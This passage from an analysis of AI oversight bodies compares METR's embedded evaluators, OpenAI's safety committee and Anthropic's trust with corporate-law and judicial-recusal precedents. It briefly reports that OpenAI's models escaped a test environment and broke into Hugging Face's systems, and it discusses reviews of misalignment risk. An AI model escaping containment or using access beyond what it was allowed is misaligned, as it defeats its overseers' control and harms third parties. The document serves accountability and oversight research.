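In the *Zuckerberg* case, which involved a similar distinction, the stockholder argued that Thiel and another director had a "founder bias", a belief that founders deserve a lot of freedom. Cleary Gottlieb reports that the Delaware Supreme Court did not think this belief would necessarily disqualify a director who acted in good faith. An overseer's general trust in technology founders is an opinion, but she also has a tie if she trusts a particular founder because he launched her career.

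### Access that a company can withdraw

Embedded evaluators depend on AI companies even when they take no money from them. The best evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company, and an evaluator who has seen it can write reports that nobody else can. If the company ended her access, she would lose the evidence and much of the standing it gave her.

Six METR evaluators at Anthropic have access to the company's equipment, workspace and internal tools, EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI's embedded evaluators, from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, also publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact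 confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs. Evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR's staff could easily meet the equity condition, but it is less clear how people who work in Anthropic's offices, on its computers and with its data can be operationally independent of it.

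Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. A month before Anthropic announced its terms, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Anthropic has since given up the veto, which partly answers the objection. But a bank cannot remove its supervisors for writing a critical report, while METR needs Anthropic's continued consent to stay.

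Gyges also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre which hosts some of them. He wrote that an accountant who had lived with the people she was auditing would usually have to withdraw. METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but they make it more important that its access does not depend on the companies' goodwill.

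Some of a company's powers over a report do more damage than others. A veto is the worst, because the public may never learn that the report existed. Redaction does less harm if the evaluator can say that something is missing. A delay can be harmless for a report on long-term trends, but a warning that arrives three months after a launch is too late to affect it. OpenAI can only request a delay, though an evaluator who hopes to return next year may find the request hard to refuse. Ending or not renewing an evaluator's access leaves the report intact but makes the next evaluator more careful.

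METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can remove from an assessment without having a veto. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say which important evidence they affected.

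Anthropic's reason is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors, and publishing them could increase the risk METR was assessing. But the redactions also leave readers to take much of the argument on trust. In the earlier example, the evaluator became more honest because other researchers could check her work, and heavy redactions weaken that incentive even when they are all justified.

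METR's access still revealed something outsiders could not have found. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called an overall factor above 2 plausible. METR used figures in that version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

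### What METR's October criticism shows

METR had published a harsher review two weeks earlier. It covered the section of the August risk report in which Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals of their own. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

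METR wrote this review under older terms, which gave Anthropic the right to veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. METR made minor changes after the company commented, but the review's conclusions stayed the same.

This is good evidence that METR will criticise Anthropic in public and that Anthropic will sometimes allow it to. Five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that it was giving METR much more access. Anthropic probably already knew the review's contents, because it had the right to see and veto it. If so, the criticism did not stop it from expanding the relationship.

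A published critical review is limited evidence about what happens to reviews in general. If an evaluator writes ten reviews under terms that give the company a veto, and the company blocks the two damning ones, the public sees eight mild reviews and may conclude that the company is doing well. When one critical review is published, outsiders know that the company did not block everything, but they still can't tell how many other critical reviews there were. There is no sign that Anthropic has vetoed a METR review. The new terms are better because the old ones made it hard for an outsider to rule that out.

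Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, so they could criticise the company's reasoning but could not look for evidence the company had left out.

Finally, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. The criticism was embarrassing, but it gave customers no reason to stop using the models, and METR did not ask Anthropic to withdraw one. An evaluator faces much more pressure if she concludes, a week before a major launch, that the model is too dangerous to release. METR's willingness to call a report inadequate makes it more likely that METR would report such a conclusion, but it did not have to do so in the October review.

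## Appointment, removal, information and staff

An AI company's chief executive might choose a retired hospital director for its safety committee. She has no friends at the company, owns none of its shares and wants no further job. But the chief executive can decline to renew her term each December, the team that built a model writes the only report she sees about it, and she has no staff to check the team's work. A judge assessing her independence would see no problem in her past, but she would find it hard to delay a release that the chief executive wanted.

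Delaware courts have faced this problem with special committees whose members looked independent on paper. They consider how a committee worked as well as whom its members knew.

### The usual way to become a director

Delaware's rule that directors can be independent of the person who chose them goes back at least to *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984). In that case, a stockholder complained that a man with 47% of a company's stock had picked every director. The Delaware Supreme Court replied that this was "the usual way a person becomes a corporate director". The court gave more weight to how carefully directors did the job.

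Somebody has to choose directors, and without this rule a company with a controller could have no independent ones. The rule can be reconciled with *Caperton* because the coal executive there helped to choose a judge knowing which case that judge would hear, whereas a controller usually picks directors long before any particular dispute. Timing should matter for AI overseers too. A member who joins a safety committee a month before it votes on a disputed model deserves more scrutiny than one who joined three years earlier.

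### Committees that did not bargain

*Kahn v. Tremont* (1997) concerned Tremont's purchase of a block of shares from Valhi, which owned 44% of Tremont. Harold Simmons controlled both Valhi and the company whose shares were sold. A committee of three outside directors had approved the price. Its chairman had earlier been a paid consultant to Simmons's companies, and he did most of the work because the other two members stayed away from meetings with the advisers. A general counsel who served both Tremont and Valhi had suggested the committee's lawyers, and the committee's financial adviser was affiliated with a bank that had earned large fees from Simmons's companies.

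The Delaware Supreme Court held that the committee had not functioned independently, so its approval did not shift the burden of proof to the stockholders. Simmons's side still had to show that the price was fair.

Capable members with few ties can also fail. In 2004 Grupo México, which owned about 54% of the mining company Southern Peru, proposed selling Southern Peru its private Mexican mining business for shares worth $3.1 billion. Southern Peru's board asked a committee to "evaluate" the proposal, without expressly giving it power to negotiate or look for a different deal. The committee's bankers at first valued the business far below the asking price. The members then turned to other valuation methods that made the price look reasonable, and they approved a deal worth about what Grupo México had asked for.

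Leo Strine, then a trial judge, wrote in the 2011 *Southern Peru* decision that the members had a "controlled mindset". They had treated the controller's deal as the only one available and worked out how to justify it. Damages and interest came to more than $2 billion, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in 2012.

An AI safety committee could slip into the same habit. If managers ask which safeguards a model needs for its launch on 3 March, members may spend all their time on the safeguards and never ask whether the company should launch it in March. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, so it has the formal power that Southern Peru's committee lacked, but its members still have to think of refusal as a normal outcome.

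### Oracle buys its founder's other company

Oracle's purchase of NetSuite in 2016 shows how different a committee can look before and after a trial. Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, owned about 28% of Oracle and 40% of NetSuite, which sold business software over the internet. For every $1 billion Oracle overpaid, he would lose about $280 million as an Oracle stockholder and gain $400 million as a NetSuite one, a net gain of about $120 million. Bloomberg Law's *Larry Ellison Defeats Conflict Claim on Oracle-NetSuite Deal* (2023) reports that the price was $9.3 billion and that the stockholders who sued thought it was $3 billion too high.

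They had not asked Oracle's board to sue first. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock (2018), in *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation*, therefore had to decide whether the board could have considered such a request impartially. He ruled out Ellison and three senior executives, then found reason to doubt three of the eight outside directors, which made seven of twelve. At that stage he had to accept the stockholders' allegations as true:

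- George Conrades had roles in several businesses that dealt with Oracle or worked in markets where it bought companies. Oracle paid him $468,645 in 2016.
- Renée James sat on the boards of two companies that worked with Oracle, and had said she wanted to run a large technology company. Safra Catz, Oracle's co-chief executive, had publicly called her a close friend.
- Naomi Seligman, whose independence was also in dispute in *Beam v. Stewart*, had founded a consulting firm with her husband. Ellison spoke at its events, and the couple owned two flats on a Hawaiian island that was almost entirely his.

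All three also had reason to fear losing their seats. They served on the committee that set executives' pay, and stockholders other than Ellison had repeatedly voted against that pay. In 2013 those stockholders withheld about 60% of their votes from Conrades and Seligman, so the two may have needed Ellison's votes to stay on the board. According to the complaint, Ellison had forced out a director and a company president years earlier after they crossed him. Glasscock noted that the possible loss of a director's fees is not normally enough to show dependence, but he counted it together with each director's other ties.

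Conrades and James were two of the three members of the special committee that had negotiated the purchase, so the committee looked badly compromised judging by the complaint alone.

### What the trial found

After a ten-day trial, the judge in *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation* (Glasscock, 2023) found the committee "well-functioning and independent of Ellison". By then the stockholders had stopped relying on the alleged ties, so he did not decide on a full record whether those ties were harmless. Micheletti, in *Post-Trial Oracle Ruling Provides a Roadmap for Navigating Transactions*, writes that the stockholders no longer challenged two of the members by the trial. After the trial, they dropped their claim that the third depended on Ellison to become a chief executive. The judge thought that theory had "some odor of denigrating" the ability of women executives to succeed on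 merit. Micheletti's law firm had advised the committee, so he had an interest in presenting its work as a model.

The evidence about the committee's work was still strong. Oracle's board had given the committee full power over the purchase, including the power to reject it and consider other companies. Its members hired their own lawyers and bankers. They chose the investment bank Moelis largely because it raised alternatives to NetSuite and showed that it could challenge Oracle's managers. They also approved rules that barred Ellison from discussing the purchase with anyone but them. Oracle's managers presented their figures and left while the committee deliberated.

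Seitz (2025) describes the bargaining in *In re Oracle Corporation Derivative Litigation*, the decision on appeal. The committee offered $100 a share and NetSuite asked for $125. The committee went up to $106, NetSuite came down to $120, and the committee members were prepared to abandon the deal. NetSuite then resumed talks and eventually accepted $109, a dollar below Oracle's ceiling. When NetSuite's largest outside stockholder pressed for $133, the committee refused to raise its price. Ellison would have gained from a higher price, so this was good evidence that he was not directing the committee.

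The committee's arrangement with Moelis was weaker. The bank would earn $17 million if the purchase went through but only $1 million if the committee turned it down. The members recognised that this gave their adviser a reason to favour the deal, but doubted they could get good advice on other terms. They rejected a fee that would have risen with the price. Glasscock had accepted the committee's choice in 2018 as one made in good faith, while allowing that one could reasonably disagree with it. An AI safety committee that hires outside testers can avoid the problem by paying them the same whether or not they clear the model.

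Both rulings can be right, because the 2018 ruling concerned whether the directors could decide to sue Ellison and the 2023 ruling concerned whether the committee had bargained properly over a purchase. The case still suggests that ties are an imperfect guide to behaviour, and that records of a committee's work can be better evidence. Oracle's stockholders got those records only by suing. The public knows who the SSC's members are and some of their ties, but has no minutes of their meetings.

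### Information from the people under review

On appeal, the stockholders argued that Ellison had misled the committee by not disclosing his plans for NetSuite. He had also not told the committee about a phone call in which he reassured NetSuite's co-founder about the company's future within Oracle. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in Ellison's favour in January 2025, but simplified the law in a way that helps committees.

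The trial judge had used a five-part test, and Seitz dropped the part about whether the board was inattentive or ineffective. A director or officer who withholds material information from the board, or otherwise misleads it, is disloyal even if the board is doing its job well. Information is material if a reasonable committee member would have thought it significant. Ellison's plans were not material, partly because the committee already knew that NetSuite was making the changes he favoured.

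Seitz also doubted that Ellison should have volunteered his plans, since the stockholders would probably then have accused him of interfering. Oracle's committee could largely solve that problem by keeping him away, because other people knew enough about NetSuite. A safety committee cannot keep away the managers and researchers who built a model, because they know the most about its faults. It has to listen to them and find some way to check what they say.

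There may also be a legal gap at OpenAI. Officers of its public benefit corporation (PBC) owe their duty of candour to that company's board, but the SSC is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An officer who kept a bad test result from the SSC might argue that he had no fiduciary duty to tell it. The restructuring agreements partly fill this gap by giving the nonprofit a right to information, which covers the PBC's advanced research, models and employees, according to Not For Private Gain. The right is broad, but it only helps if the committee knows what to ask for.

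### Eleven directors, nine of them on both boards

Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, bringing it to eleven directors. All of them except Christiano and Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, also sit on the PBC's board. The agreements with the attorneys general required a second Foundation director who was not on the PBC's board, and Christiano fills that role. Shortly before he joined, Not For Private Gain criticised OpenAI for not yet naming that director.

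The overlap weakens the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the PBC's directors. If the Foundation's board wanted to dismiss a PBC director for neglecting safety, nine of its eleven members would be voting on a colleague or on themselves. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need four of those nine to vote with them to make a majority. In 2025 Not For Private Gain warned that the power would be "effectively meaningless" if the directors on both boards were loyal mainly to the company.

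That is a real danger, but complete separation would have a drawback too. Directors who attend the PBC's meetings hear about new products early, while an entirely separate board would depend on managers to tell it. As a compromise, the California agreement lets the SSC's chair observe the PBC's board meetings without becoming a PBC director. Other Foundation-only directors could have the same right.

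Stockholders have less power over the SSC than it may seem. On a board of nine, they can remove at most three PBC directors in twelve months. The Foundation alone chooses the replacements, so stockholders who remove a cautious director cannot install a reckless one. They also cannot remove anyone from the Foundation's board, so an SSC member who sat on both boards could lose her PBC seat and stay on the committee.

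Informal pressure is probably more dangerous to independence than the formal rules on removal. Regardless of those rules, a director considering dismissing a chief executive now knows that most of the board members who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their own seats.

### What the safety committee sees, and who helps it

Kolter's testimony that the SSC formally requested two delays, and held up other models by asking for more data, remains the main public evidence of how it uses its powers. The requests for data suggest that members read what they receive and notice when something is missing. But it is much easier to spot a missing result in a risk report than to discover a problem that the report omits altogether.

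The members are part-time directors. If five people each worked one day a week for the committee, their combined time would equal that of one full-time employee, while OpenAI could have dozens of people preparing the documents they read. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the Foundation had hired people for grants and general operations. In September 2026 the Foundation also had no chief executive.

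The coalition campaigned against the restructuring, and there may be staff whom OpenAI has not mentioned. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing a headcount. The agreements already oblige the PBC to provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, and the cost would be small. Ten specialists at $500,000 a year each would cost $5 million, or 0.5% of the $1 billion that the Foundation planned to spend over a year.

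The SSC should choose those specialists itself. A researcher on loan from OpenAI would know its systems well, but she would eventually go back to work for the managers whose reports she had checked. The lawyers in *Tremont* posed a similar problem because a man who worked for the seller had recommended them.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the SSC would oversee the investigation. By September it was still not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the models.

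If the SSC did not know, its power to halt a release gave little protection, because the models did the damage during testing. If it did know, it is overseeing an inquiry that may have to examine its own conduct. Similarly, Leon Panetta, the third member of the Oracle committee that bought NetSuite, later served on the special litigation committee that investigated the purchase. Oracle's stockholders could have objected to him but did not, whereas the public has no such opportunity to object to the SSC.

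It is also unclear how far the committee's authority extends to testing, because OpenAI has not explained publicly which actions count as "safety and security" and so need the committee's approval. The contract and an earlier board document defining the committee's role are unpublished. Staff would help the committee only if the contract lets them look at experiments long before a model is ready to sell.

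### The three dismissed researchers

Overseers also learn about problems from a company's employees. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was the manner of communication with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals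 had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reason to forbid its staff to tell even a trusted evaluator details that would help someone steal a model. An employee could break such a rule while trying to give the evaluator what it needed.

The remaining employees' beliefs about the dispute may affect oversight more than its merits. An engineer who has noticed a flaw in a safety test can't check whether the three deserved to lose their jobs, but she knows that contact with METR was part of the dispute. She may say nothing at her next meeting with an evaluator, or send everything through a manager first. The evaluator's report would then be less accurate, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell.

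Oracle's special committee approved its own rules on who could discuss NetSuite with whom, and directed them at the founder who had the conflict of interest. OpenAI, by contrast, applied its own policies to people who were in contact with an overseer. It would be safer for the SSC to approve the rules on what employees may tell evaluators, and to hear from an employee before the company dismisses her for breaking them. The SSC could still uphold a dismissal for leaking secrets. Employees would have more reason to trust the decision if it did not rest only with the managers whose work they had criticised.

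### How Anthropic's trustees get their seats

Anthropic chose the first trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Existing trustees now select new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", according to Anthropic's announcement of a later appointment. Consultation could mean anything from telling Anthropic about a choice as a courtesy to letting it informally veto candidates.

On balance, letting the trustees choose their successors is better than letting Anthropic appoint them, because a chief executive who disliked the trustees could not replace them when their terms ended. But a body that chooses its own members can become a group of like-minded people, and Anthropic chose the first trustees.

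Trustees serve one-year terms, according to loops. If reappointment depends on a vote of the trustees, someone who often disagrees with the others could lose her seat within months. A single term of five or six years would give her more freedom, but the trust would be stuck for longer with a trustee who turned out to be lazy or careless.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given the trust's directors a majority on the board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, which ended that first majority. No interference by the company is publicly known to have caused the vacancy, but by early October, more than four months later, the trustees had still not made the appointment that would restore their majority.

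The trustees also depend on others for information. The prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Two of the four trustees in office in late October ran other organisations. Unless the trustees have their own staff, they will learn about a dangerous model mainly from Anthropic's managers, the directors they have chosen or an evaluator's published report. If they learn about a risk only after the launch, they can replace a director but cannot recall the model.

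### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's prospectus divides its stock into five classes, and the trust's power depends on who can vote on what.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors and others, including the co-founders | The remaining 49.9% on general matters |
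| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote |

The founders' 50.1% does not let them replace the trust's directors in an ordinary election, because only the Class T share counts there. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, their 50.1% is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The 50.1% ends once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for ninety days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could outlast the founders' control.

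The greater threat to the trustees is the "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without their consent. In 2023 Anthropic's outside lawyers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the required supermajority would increase as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique published before the share offering, questioned how much the trust's powers were worth if stockholders could remove them on terms that outsiders could not read.

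loops looked for those terms in the certificate of incorporation that applied in early October 2026. It allowed the trust's share to become ordinary stock only with the trustees' consent, so any power to overrule them had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict whom the trust could appoint. The founders' and employees' special shares, which on Mowshowitz's reading let the two groups together overrule the trust, came later with the prospectus.

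Outsiders learn very little from the word "supermajority" unless they also know the percentage required. For example, if the founders' 50.1% counted towards a single combined vote, a 60% threshold would require only about a fifth of the other votes, while a 90% threshold would require about four-fifths. These thresholds are hypothetical, and a separate vote by employees would work differently.

There is a good case for having a way to overrule the trustees, because five people who choose their own successors could make a terrible mistake or lose interest in the job, and nobody could otherwise correct them. Requiring the employees' agreement may also restrain the founders, because many of Anthropic's staff care about safety and might refuse to help rush out a dangerous model.

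The trustees are supposed to oversee the work of the founders and employees, many of whom also own shares that could lose value in a long delay. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023, so an employee vote could easily strengthen a popular founder. Even if nobody ever used the override, trustees who expected the founders and staff to reverse an unpopular decision might choose directors whom both groups already liked.

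## Disclosure, challenge and remedies

Suppose the husband of a member of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) buys shares in a company that supplies OpenAI with chips. If the member alone must notice the purchase, decide whether it matters and act on that decision, even the strictest rule on financial stakes depends on her memory and judgment. US federal judges have long worked under a similar arrangement, and journalists have checked how well it works.

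### Judges who rule on themselves

A party who thinks a federal judge has a conflict usually has to ask that judge to withdraw, and the same judge rules on the request. An appeals court can review a refusal, but often only after the trial has ended. California and Texas, the two most populous states, have different rules. California generally forbids judges to rule on challenges to their own impartiality, and a Texas judge who will not step aside must refer the request to another judge.

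In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* compared about 700 federal judges' financial disclosure forms for 2010 to 2018 with lists of the cases they had heard. According to ABA Journal's *131 federal judges oversaw cases involving companies*, 131 of the judges, nearly one in five, had heard a total of 685 cases involving companies in which they or their families owned stock. Rodney Gilstrap, a trial judge in Texas, accounted for 138 of the cases. He said he had not thought he needed to withdraw from a case if it required little or no action from him, or if the stock was in a trust for his wife.

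Other judges blamed their clerks, or misspellings in the lists of names that the courts' software used to check for conflicts. Julia Smith Gibbons, an appeals judge, wrote an opinion in favour of Ford after a financial adviser had bought Ford stock for her husband's retirement account. She said she had misunderstood the rule.

The courts replied that these cases made up less than 0.03% of the 2.5 million civil cases filed in the period. That figure understates the problem, because a judge's shares can create this conflict only when the company is in court, and a great many civil cases involve no listed company. About two-thirds of the judges ruled in favour of their financial interests on contested motions, but that does not show that the shares influenced them, because large companies can afford good lawyers and also win many motions before judges who own none of their stock.

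The parties in these cases had little chance of finding out, because the forms were not online and could take years to obtain. After the newspaper contacted the judges, 56 of them said they would notify the parties in 329 lawsuits.

Reporters had found similar problems before. The courts introduced their conflict-checking software after a *Washington Post* investigation in 2006, according to Northeastern University's *Federal judges’ financial conflicts add to mistrust of the judicial system*. The Center for Public Integrity later examined the disclosure forms of 255 federal appeals judges and found 26 conflicts. The judges had disclosed the information, but outsiders had to compare the forms with the cases to find the conflicts.

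### What Congress and the Supreme Court changed

Congress responded to the *Journal*'s findings with the Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act of May 2022. Judges must now report most trades in stocks and bonds worth more than $1,000 within 45 days, and the public can search the reports online. Previously, anyone who wanted a judge's disclosure form had to request it from the courts, which told the judge who was asking (Diaz and Alagna, 2023, *The Courthouse Ethics and Transparency Act*). A lawyer might well have hesitated to let the judge in her client's case know that she was looking for conflicts.

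The law still does not require judges to disclose every conflict. Diaz and Alagna give the example of a judge whose ten-year-old daughter owns $50 of stock. The judge must withdraw from that company's cases but does not have to report the stock, so an outsider could not discover it. Fix the Court's *New Disclosures Regs Explain Why It's Taking So Long* (2025) also complained that the courts were slow to post annual reports. The watchdog says Congress intended the reports to appear within 90 days of the May deadline. The Act also left judges to rule first on their own recusal.

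The Supreme Court adopted its first written code of conduct in November 2023, after press reports about gifts and travel that some justices had accepted. The code follows much of section 455, the federal disqualification statute, but gives nobody the power to enforce it. Each justice decides alone whether to withdraw, and the code obliges justices to sit unless they are disqualified.

Justice Samuel Alito had to apply the Supreme Court's ethics code to himself in May 2024. Newspapers had reported that flags like those carried by some of the 2021 Capitol rioters had flown at his homes, and two senators asked him to withdraw from cases connected with the riot. He said that his wife had put up the flags, and that a reasonable person without political motives would see no need for him to withdraw. He may have been right, but he was the only person who could apply the reasonable-observer test,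 which is meant to bring in an outsider's view.

In February 2026 the court said it would use software to check the parties in its cases against lists of the justices' interests. It also changed its rules to require companies' stock symbols in court filings. These changes should catch shares that a justice has forgotten. But nobody else can overrule a justice on a disputed question such as the one about the flags.

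### OpenAI's board rules on its own members

OpenAI's public benefit corporation (PBC) has the same weakness. Paragraph 15 of the California Attorney General's agreement lets the PBC's board decide which of its own directors count towards the required independent majority.

The board has a reason to be generous when it judges independence. It has nine directors, so it needs five independent ones. Sam Altman, as chief executive, cannot be one of them. Five of the other eight appear on Not For Private Gain's list of directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. If the board decided that all five were disqualified, it would have only three independent directors. To comply with the agreement, it has to accept at least two of the five as independent or find new directors.

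As of September 2026, OpenAI had not said which directors it counted as independent or what standard it used, so outsiders cannot tell whether the board examined each tie carefully and found none large enough to matter. Not For Private Gain rated the company "potentially noncompliant" on paragraph 15, but accepted that it met the requirement if independence only means not being an employee or manager. The agreement also calls for conflict-of-interest policies and three PBC committees made up entirely of independent directors. The coalition found no public confirmation that the committees existed, and OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its conflict policy.

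80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a podcast interview from November 2025, gives a more sympathetic account of why the attorneys general accepted this. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write Not For Private Gain's reports, thought they had probably seen conflicts as an ordinary matter of corporate governance, in which a director discloses a tie and her colleagues decide whether she should recuse herself. He thought this was probably not enough for OpenAI. When his interviewer remarked that no director was known to have withdrawn from the decision to restructure the company, Whitmer replied that some might have done so without the public knowing.

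Delaware's 2025 amendments also give weight to a listed company board's findings about its own members' independence, but a stockholder can at least challenge those findings in court.

### Who could challenge the board's decision

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the most obvious challengers. California's agreement applies only to the state and the OpenAI Foundation, and disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The attorney general could argue there that the PBC's board had called a plainly compromised director independent. OpenAI would probably answer that the agreement leaves the decision to the board, so an honest determination is enough even if the attorney general disagrees.

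The attorney general might not hear about a doubtful finding that a director is independent. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes, such as a change of control or a new mission for the PBC, and the state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review those changes. Neither provision covers findings of independence. The attorney general's staff could raise such a finding at their regular meetings with OpenAI, which take place at least quarterly with senior PBC staff and twice a year with members of a Foundation committee. The attorney general's office seems willing to look into OpenAI's conduct. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the office is investigating the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

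A stockholder cannot enforce the California agreement but could sue the PBC's directors for breaching their duties, and could raise the directors' ties in that lawsuit. Delaware requires stockholders to hold a minimum stake before they can sue over a PBC's public benefit. Whitmer put that minimum at 2% of the shares, held by one stockholder or several together. At OpenAI's $852 billion valuation, 2% is about $17 billion of stock.

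To sue, stockholders in a listed PBC must hold 2% of its stock or $2 million worth, whichever is lower. The lower threshold already applies to Anthropic's stockholders, and at the offering price it came to about 24,100 shares. A pension fund could easily afford that many. But stockholders who sued to stop a profitable release would be asking the court to reduce the value of their own investment, at least for a while, so most would probably wait until an accident had cost them money.

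Members of the public have almost no way to challenge an overseer's independence. Someone injured by a model may be able to sue for the injury, but that gives her no say in who sits on the SSC. Courts generally leave it to attorneys general to enforce a charity's purposes. In California, a private person can ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, and the attorney general can refuse.

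The position at Anthropic is no better. The company's outside lawyers wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce the terms of its Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), as could groups of stockholders who had held enough of its shares for long enough. The trustees are supposed to restrain both the company and its stockholders. The lawyers did not list the public, although the trust exists for its benefit.

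### How disclosure can make advice worse

Disclosure is the mildest remedy for a conflict of interest, because the overseer keeps both the stake and the vote. It lets other people discount what the overseer tells them. Stronger remedies also depend on it, since nobody can order the sale of shares they don't know about.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, tested whether people discount biased advice enough. Volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance, with advice from other volunteers who had inspected it closely. Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high guesses suggested about $20 if the guesser did not know about this incentive and about $24 if the guesser did.

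Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice more heavily, but not by the full $4 that the advisers had added. Disclosure therefore left the guessers worse off, and their advisers made more money. The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and felt freer to do so once the guesser had been warned.

The stakes in the experiment were small, and no adviser had a professional reputation to protect. But the experiment still closely resembles AI oversight, where the public has to rely on people with access to information it can't see. An overseer who has declared her shares in OpenAI might feel that she has dealt with the conflict of interest, and then argue more freely for a release than she would have before.

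Later experiments found that disclosure can help when advisers are able to avoid conflicts of interest. In 2014 Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict. Advisers who knew they would have to disclose a conflict tended to avoid it, and their advice improved. This suggests that disclosure will do more to prevent conflicts from investments and consulting work, which an overseer can give up, than conflicts from long friendships.

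Sah, Loewenstein and Cain reported in 2013 that people who heard about an adviser's conflict of interest trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing could look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when the information came from a third party or when people could decide in private. It would therefore be better for a safety committee's secretary to circulate members' interests a few days before a meeting than for members to announce them just before the vote.

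### Waiver and recusal

A waiver lets a committee keep a good expert despite a trivial tie. The tie remains, so it matters a lot who grants the waiver.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms on which the nonprofit will send staff to work inside OpenAI for six weeks. OpenAI must approve each of them and can screen them for conflicts of interest. It has a much stronger reason to turn away someone who owns shares in Anthropic than someone who hopes to work for OpenAI, though the public would worry more about the second person.

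A stronger remedy is recusal from particular decisions. Paul Christiano sits on the SSC and is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The OpenAI Foundation announced that in his government role he would recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Excluding him from all evaluations makes sense because a government finding against a rival's model could help OpenAI.

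This recusal prevents Christiano from testing OpenAI's models for the government while he oversees the company for the Foundation. It also means that the government cannot use an experienced evaluator for those tests. He will still learn things in each job that he cannot mention in the other. The announcement describes no matching recusal at OpenAI, where the SSC might have to respond to critical findings from the centre's tests.

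A conflicted member should generally stay out of the discussion as well as the vote. In *Williams v. Pennsylvania*, the participation of a judge who had been the district attorney mattered even though his vote had not been needed, because deliberations are confidential and nobody can tell how far one judge persuaded the others. An SSC member who argued for a release for two hours and then abstained could influence the decision more than one who voted without speaking.

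### Divestment and replacement

Selling shares removes the financial stake, so nobody has to remember to withdraw when a decision involves the company. Moving the shares into an account that somebody else manages is not enough, though several judges in the *Journal*'s investigation thought it was.

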